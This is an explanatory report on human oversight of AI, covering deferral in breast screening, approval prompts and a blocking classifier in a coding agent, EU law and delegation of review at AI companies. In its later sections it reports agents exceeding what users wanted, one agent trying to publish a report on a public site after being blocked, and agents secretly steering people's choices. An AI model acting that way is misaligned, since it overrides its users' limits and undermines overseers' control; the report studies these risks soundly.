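Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It showed that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, which was its aim. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces The Lancet's press release, nonetheless reports the 12% as a reduction due to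 AI.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for more than two years, and finding them early may help those women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the least aggressive early cancers, than the standard group. The next screening rounds should give a clearer answer, because cancers that AI found early should be missing from the AI group's later results.

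The trial tested the risk score, the marks and the reduction in second readings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Removing a second reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the gain probably came from the scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists look harder at high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the mammograms with the very highest scores, so they did not simply follow the score.

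Most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in screening, and the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Less experienced readers might follow wrong scores more often, as they did in Dratsch's experiment. But a much larger German study is consistent with the trial's result. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the study covered 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI, compared with 5.7 without.

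MASAI is only a partial test of deferral. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never decided a case alone. The AI also sent the mammograms with the highest risk of cancer to a second reader, without predicting which ones a single radiologist was likely to misread. A system that learned to predict these errors might use the second readings better, but nobody has tested one in a trial like MASAI.

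### Gatekeeper or second opinion?

A gatekeeper AI examines a case first and decides whether a person needs to see it, while a second-opinion AI is used after a person has examined the case. Researchers have tried both in breast screening. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study in which Dembrower and colleagues simulated a gatekeeper on past Swedish mammograms, with no radiologist reading those that scored below a threshold. They concluded that the AI could have cleared many women alone without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises a later trial by Dembrower and colleagues, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it.

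| | Gatekeeper | Second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a person examines | Only those the AI passes on | All of them |
| Effect on workload | Reduces it | Usually adds to it |
| Errors nobody may catch | Cases the AI wrongly clears | Cases that both the person and the AI get wrong |

In *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, Dai and Singh (2024) compare these two roles for AI with a mathematical model in which the first opinion anchors the final diagnosis. In the model, a second opinion from AI leads to fewer missed diagnoses than an AI gatekeeper or no AI, but it can increase false alarms. The gatekeeper suits patients who are unlikely to have the disease, while the second opinion suits those who are likely to have it. For some patients in between, not using AI is best in the model, because the harm from anchoring outweighs the value of the extra information.

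The model was applied to data on glaucoma patients. When specialists often missed the disease and a missed diagnosis was very costly, a highly sensitive AI giving second opinions cut the expected cost of errors by 38% to 68% compared with no AI. When missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment were equally costly, an AI gatekeeper cut the expected cost by about 25% to 45%. If the specialists rarely missed the disease, using AI for everyone could make results worse.

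These results depend on how people respond to a first opinion. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who classified a recording before seeing the AI's answer still gave up correct answers, so examining the patient first may protect specialists less than it does in the model.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, extend the idea beyond medicine. Their framework assigns AI one of three roles according to a task's risk and complexity:

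- autonomous, for simple tasks with low risk, such as approving routine time off;
- assistive, for tasks in the middle, such as inspecting infrastructure;
- adversarial, for complex tasks with high risk, where the AI challenges a person's decision, much as a second opinion does.

This is a sensible starting point for deciding who should go first, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Dai and Singh use "risk" to mean the probability that a patient has the disease, while in the framework it means the harm an error could do. A patient who is unlikely to have a deadly disease could therefore be low-risk in the first sense and high-risk in the second. Afroogh and colleagues also report Dai and Singh's 38% to 68% cost saving as a reduction in missed diagnoses. They quote the advice to avoid AI for intermediate-risk cases, yet recommend assistive AI for intermediate-risk tasks. They acknowledge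 that researchers still need to validate the framework in particular fields.

The choice also depends on what would happen without the gatekeeper. Dai and Singh note that fewer than 15% of people with diabetes get the recommended yearly check for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. An AI in a local clinic that refers only positive cases will miss some disease, but many of its patients would otherwise not have been examined.

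### How deferral fails

A deferral system sends a person the cases where its confidence is low, so the errors it makes with high confidence are not sent for review. The BlueCruise crashes were failures of this kind, since the cars had not identified the obstacle and did not request a takeover. In MASAI, radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the standard group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that these cancers get low AI scores. But if they did get low scores, most would have only one reader, who would also have seen the reassuring score.

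Errors the AI makes with high confidence are also hard to discover. As Saketos and colleagues point out, a system learns the correct answer only for the cases it defers. If it overestimates its accuracy at some confidence level, it stops deferring those cases and gets no evidence that it was wrong. Their algorithm starts with a low estimate of its accuracy and defers cases until reviewers' answers support a higher one. However, Saketos and colleagues assume that the AI's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. Where it can change, reviewers need to keep checking a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

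That sample has to be large enough to show whether the system's error estimates are accurate. Suppose a system keeps 9,000 cases a month because it estimates a 1% chance of error in each, but the true rate is 3%. It will make about 270 errors instead of 90. Reviewers who check 1% of these cases can expect to find about three errors instead of one, a difference that could be chance. If they check 10%, they can expect to find about 27 instead of nine, which is clear evidence of a problem.

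A threshold works well only if the probabilities it uses are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and deferrals when those probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Scores calibrated in one hospital can become wrong when the patients or equipment change. With a threshold of 12%, a system that reports an 8% chance of error when the true chance is 16% will keep cases it should pass to a person.

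MASAI had a mild version of this problem. The developers had set the scores so that about 10% of mammograms would get a 10, but only 7.2% did. At 10%, radiologists would have done about 1,500 more readings, and their workload would have fallen by about 43% instead of 44%. The mismatch probably did little harm because a radiologist read every mammogram. With a gatekeeper, a similar shift could keep more patients with cancer from reaching a radiologist.

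Deferral also gives reviewers a harder mix of cases. If a hospital measures its doctors' error rate on ordinary cases, it will underestimate their error rate on the hard ones that the system sends them. In the earlier example, a designer who assumed a human error rate of 10% when the true rate was 20% would set the threshold at 12% instead of 22%. Every case where the AI's chance of error fell between those two thresholds would go to a person who was more likely than the AI to get it wrong, or not better by enough to justify the review. As the AI improves and keeps more cases, the ones it passes on may become harder, so the hospital has to keep measuring its doctors' error rate on them. Reviewers also lose the easy cases that gave them a rest and reminded them what a normal case looks like.

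Finally, the reviewer may receive a case without its context. In Madras and colleagues' model, the person is assumed to have information the AI lacks, such as the result of an extra test. That advantage disappears if the reviewer receives only a scan and a request for an answer. The reviewer can look up the patient's history, but if that raises the cost of review from 2 to 8, the threshold rises from 12% to 18%. The same problem arises when an AI agent stops to ask its user a question and the user has not been following its work.

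The system should give the reviewer the patient's history, what it has already checked and why it deferred. It is less clear whether the system should include its tentative answer, which may save time but can also anchor the reviewer. As a compromise, radiologists in the MASAI trial saw the overall risk score immediately but saw the system's marks only after they had looked for themselves.

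## When is a human approval step a real check?

An approval step is a real check only if the person is much more likely to refuse a bad action than a good one. Data from a coding agent suggest that people who must approve every action mostly stop checking. People push back on whole plans far more often than on single actions, but nobody has shown that they catch more mistakes that way. The European Union will require that people can oversee high-risk AI effectively, but it has no agreed standard yet for testing whether they can.

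### What the person needs

As in any handoff, the person needs the authority to refuse and enough time to review each request. If the same request comes back a minute after they refuse it, or they get into trouble for slowing the work, they will learn to approve. Time is scarce because a developer may get hundreds of permission requests a day, and reviewing 200 requests at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes.

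Approvers also need information from a source other than the system requesting approval. If an agent describes a command as "removing old test files" when the command deletes a shared folder, an approver who reads only the description cannot find the error.

The best evidence that an approval step works is that reviewers refuse requests more often as the risk rises. The overall approval rate is little evidence, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. To tell them apart, someone has to show both reviewers dangerous requests and count the refusals.

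### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

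Many users had also arranged to get fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic then tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic also gave the commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an agent's action.

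| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People did especially badly on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing six out of 116 (5%). They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

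Anthropic was defending its plan to make the classifier's approval, rather than the user's, the default in its own product. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer would. Anthropic also does not report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so the testers who saw it after 50 others may simply have been people who click quickly. These problems could change the figures a good deal, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

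A reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command, so false alarms matter too. Users reject about 3% of ordinary prompts, for various reasons. In an earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. People refused dangerous commands about 4.5 times as often as ordinary ones, while the classifier blocked them more than 200 times as often. Both ratios are rough because they combine different groups of people and different versions of the classifier.

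The classifier does less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and the earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepts that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

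Data from real use also favour the classifier, though less convincingly. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

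### When the agent returns control

Under the new default, called auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Other actions, such as running commands or sending data elsewhere, go to the classifier unless the user has allowed them with a narrow rule. A fast filter that errs towards blocking examines each action first, and a slower step reconsiders those it flags.

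The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. When the company restored them, along with the results of earlier commands, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far. This is some evidence that independent information helps a reviewer, although the reviewer here was a machine.

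After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system goes back to asking the user about each action. If no user is present, the process ends.

A developer who gets control back this way may have paid no attention to the task for an hour, and now has to make the kind of decision that the testers made badly. But a rare request that follows three blocks is a much clearer warning than the sixtieth routine prompt. Anthropic reports no test of how well people decide at this point.

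### Actions, plans and interruptions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. A plan describes the agent's proposed work before it starts, so users can compare it with what they want. But the 39% does not measure how many bad plans users catch, because they may reject a sound plan after thinking of a better one, and Anthropic planted dangerous commands but not dangerous plans.

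Approving a plan also does not protect against steps that were not in it. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but a classifier blocked it. A person could have considered the original plan carefully before approving it and still not have prevented the attempt.

A third option is to let the agent work while the user watches and interrupts when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that users move towards this as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9%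 among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users are monitoring actively rather than giving up oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical account of the same figures, under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. If their turns contain more actions, they may interrupt less often per action than beginners.

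Most interruptions probably have little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17%). The study did not measure how many harmful actions people stopped or how many they noticed too late.

| | Approve each action | Approve a plan | Watch and interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
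| When the person decides | Before every action | Once, before the work starts | When they notice a problem |
| Main weakness | Approval becomes a habit | The agent may depart from the plan | Harm may be done before anyone notices |
| Evidence from Claude Code | People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands | Users reject 39% of plans; nobody has measured how many bad ones they catch | Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns; nobody has measured how much harm this prevents |

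Watching is safest when a person can undo the agent's actions. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API. Claude classified the actions, so the figure is approximate. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. A person could properly check eight approval requests a day and watch the other actions or leave them to a classifier.

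The agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But as with other kinds of deferral, an agent will not ask when it is confident but wrong.

A developer can choose among these arrangements however capable the agent is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more generally that autonomy is a design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The company would benefit from not having this requirement, but its later test with dangerous commands supports the same conclusion.

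### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and policing. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people who oversee them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions;
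- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button that brings it to a safe state.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

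None of this applies yet. Many high-risk systems were originally due to be covered from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

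One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

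Article 14 is strongest on the power to refuse. It does not mention time to decide or require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors, although a future standard could require this measurement. Making people aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy. The physicians who followed planted errors from ChatGPT had just completed a 20-hour course on AI. Practitioners in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, add that overseers need training and authority, and that oversight cannot deal with every risk.

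The Act has separate requirements for accuracy, data quality, cybersecurity and other matters. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that human oversight is for the risks that remain despite these requirements. Overseers are therefore in the same position as Bainbridge's control-room operators, who had to handle whatever the engineers could not.

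### Oversight that protects the system

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. He argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. For example, a welfare agency could adopt an inaccurate fraud score and answer critics by pointing to the official who approves each decision, without ever having to defend its use of the score.

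Green proposed requiring the agency to justify the algorithm before using it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then to submit that justification to public review. US policy has not moved far in this direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in both White House and state proposals.

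Green's first claim is too strong if it means that oversight never helps, since the physicians in the heart-sound experiment resisted some of the failing AI's bad advice. But the second claim holds even if some reviewers are good, because an agency that has never measured its reviewers' performance cannot honestly offer them as a safeguard.

After an accident, those reviewers can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases was the crash of Air France 447, where it is easy to blame the pilots and overlook how the automation had prepared them for that moment.

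Approval steps make it easy to blame the nearest person unfairly, because they leave a record. If a developer approves a destructive command after 60 harmless ones, the log will show that a person allowed it, but not that almost anyone else would have done the same. A driver with a legal duty to take over can be in a similar position. Sometimes the nearest person is at fault, as with the drunk BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia. A fair investigator would ask what a typical person would have done with the same time and information.

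### Reasons to keep a human decision

Some reasons for keeping a person in charge do not depend on accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or is refused asylum may want an answerable official, one who can hear their side, explain the decision and change it. Some people also believe that a decision such as a prison sentence should come from someone who can understand what prison is like, even if a machine would predict reoffending better.

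Another reason is that some approvals are decisions about what the user wants, not predictions. Only the owner of some files, for example, can decide whether they want to delete them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A more accurate model would make fewer such mistakes, but it would still be guessing what the user wants instead of asking.

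Following these arguments does harm if the person makes the decisions worse. Knowing whom to blame is little comfort to a patient whose doctor overrules a correct diagnosis. Answerability also requires an official who understands the case well enough to explain it and has the power to change the result. An official who signs 300 machine-written decisions a day doesn't make them more accurate or give anyone a real hearing. It may be better to let the system decide routine cases and give that official time to hear appeals properly.

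### When companies hand over approval itself

AI companies have the same problem with their own agents, on a much larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, describes how these companies are delegating AI research to agents. The paper calls the process "Handoff". Agents first take over the work, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions about what to do next.

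Their argument begins with bottlenecks. Let *h* be the share of a project's original time that goes on human steps, and suppose AI makes everything else *s* times faster. By a rule from computing called Amdahl's law,

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*]**

If human steps take 20% of a project's time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the project runs 3.6 times as fast, but human steps now take up 71% of the remaining time. Halving the human time would have sped up the project by 11% before AI. Now it would speed it up by 56%, so the company has a much stronger reason to cut human review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

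Anthropic and OpenAI have already handed most of the review to AI. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its main internal platform, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at the two companies review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. That small share may be acceptable, since most of the activity is routine and the monitors select what people read. But neither company has published a test of how well its human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

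Human review can also be too slow. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 records a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read 5,000 flagged records, although a company would presumably review faster in an emergency.

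People still make the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model or start an expensive training run, but there are early signs of change. Anthropic estimates that its AI "leads" 26% of its research and development work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the results. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect to complete the process in 2027 or 2028. They mainly fear that an agent with goals its developers did not intend could then influence how the company trains and tests the next model. This is a forecast, but human approval is weak whether or not it proves correct.

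A person's formal approval may be a weak check if an agent prepares the options. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each agent had a secret instruction to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. This suggests that an agent can largely determine a choice that a person formally makes, although the figure alone does not show how many people would have chosen that option anyway.

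Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate and disclose any that an agent makes anyway. They also propose planting flawed proposals among the real ones and reporting how many of the flawed ones people reject. Such a test should also count rejections of sound proposals, or a manager who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It would need many proposals too, but major decisions are rare. If managers rejected eight of ten planted proposals, their true rejection rate for flawed proposals could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it was considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, but it has not said which ones.

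## Which design measures help people catch a wrong recommendation?

People approved 86% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted, so asking people for a decision does not make them check. Cognitive forcing is the best-supported way to improve checking. It usually means people record their own answer before they see the AI's, and it has reduced errors in some experiments but failed in others. A warning signal from other AI models also helped physicians in one trial. Explanations are less dependable because they can make both right and wrong answers more convincing.

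### Answering before seeing the AI

People rarely weigh each AI recommendation separately, according to Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in *To Trust or to Think*. They form a general impression of how good the AI is and then follow or ignore it. Cognitive forcing is meant to break this habit. Someone who has recorded an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

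Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

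| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals. Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy, because more mistakes when the AI was right seem to have offset most of the gain. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people in the forcing designs were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

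Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In those cases, forcing gave people who enjoy hard thinking a larger improvement in choosing both the right ingredient and the best substitute. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient alone.

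The strongest recent result in favour of forcing comes from the experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Participants read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate error, such as treating a quiet student as uninterested despite evidence of good work.

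| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and reason both correct, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Plan and reason both correct, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it did about as well as a group with no AI. When the advice was good, the small difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. The researcher did not preregister the analysis and chose scenarios in which the misleading advice looked plausible.

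Prompts that come after people have seen the AI's work have been less effective. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some got no questions. People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who got the "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than those who got no questions. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. The paper's conclusion that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. Participants'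 opinions were a poor guide to which questions worked better, since they rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

#### Why the results differ

In the heart-sound trial, answering first did not help. The trial was small, but chance probably does not explain the whole conflict with the trainee teachers' 16-point gain, because the rough confidence interval for the trial's last block excludes a gain that large.

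What people could do when they disagreed with the AI may explain more. The trainees had recorded a reason as well as an answer, and could compare it with the AI's reason and the written scenario. The physicians had only a recording and an AI verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", so they could only weigh their own reliability against the AI's. If this explanation is right, forcing works best when a disagreement gives people something to check. No experiment has tested this directly, and the two studies also differed in participants, tasks and share of wrong advice.

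The order in which the clinician and the AI give their opinions may matter less when both opinions are good. In a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system in which the clinician and the AI each assessed a case before the AI compared their assessments. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, reports that clinicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

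Answering before seeing the AI's advice takes time and can make that advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. But Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first may preserve doctors' skills. It may also reassure patients. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in the study's scenario made an independent assessment first.

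### Explanations that are quick to check

People often treat an explanation as a sign of competence, even though it should expose bad reasoning. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct, in a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft.

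Later experiments found a similar problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. With an explanation as well, they answered 48.8% correctly but were more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised confidence in the AI's answers without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

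Explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites. For example, checking a route already drawn through a maze is much quicker than finding one.

Whether a check is worth doing depends partly on how long it takes. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and each uncaught error wastes 30 minutes of a programmer's time. A check that catches every error then saves an average of three minutes per recommendation, so a programmer would sensibly skip a ten-minute check but do a one-minute one. An explanation helps if it makes checking take less time than it saves on average, but a long explanation may make checking slower.

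The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A screen with one button for "accept" and a long form for "reject" will therefore tend to let more errors through.

#### Step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation on 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each.

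Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those whose AI gave little or no explanation. But the reasoning did not clearly help them catch errors. They followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% among those given little or no explanation. When the AI listed five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so people stop considering what it leaves out.

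These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the format. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain answer, so some of the radiologists' gain probably came from better advice. Among cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The figures for wrong diagnoses also come from only four to seven cases per format, and some of those cases differed between formats.

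#### Citations as evidence

Citations let a physician check a claim against a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

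The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Supportive citations were a useful clue that the AI was right. It was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations found at least one supportive, and on 66% of the others. But when the AI was wrong and its citations seemed supportive, physicians gave up most of their correct answers. The counts are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations. Physicians already persuaded by the AI may have read its sources more generously.

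The kind of evidence an explanation gives may also matter. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of mind by 12%.

### Confidence displays

A confidence score can help people decide which answers to check, but only if it is calibrated and differs between cases. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. If it shows 80% on every case, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help people choose which cases to check. Now suppose it correctly shows 95% on half of the cases and 65% on the other half. A person who is right 75% of the time on both halves can follow the AI on the first half and their own judgement on the second. They will then be right 85% of the time, which is better than either alone.

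A calibrated score can still mislead someone who knows things the AI does not. Suppose an AI gives a group of patients a 70% chance of disease, and 70% of them have it. The doctor has read their histories. Among the half with a worrying history, 90% are ill, and among the rest, 50% are. The score is right for the group as a whole, but it is too low for the first half and too high for the second, and a doctor who defers to it ignores what the histories show. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a remedy from earlier theoretical work, calibrating the AI's scores separately for different levels of the person's own confidence.

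Confident errors are the main danger because people are least likely to check answers the AI gives with high confidence. Even with perfect calibration, one in 20 answers at 95% confidence is wrong. If the AI is overconfident and only 80% of those answers are correct, four times as many are wrong.

The best evidence that a display can help comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three AI models from other families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6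 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

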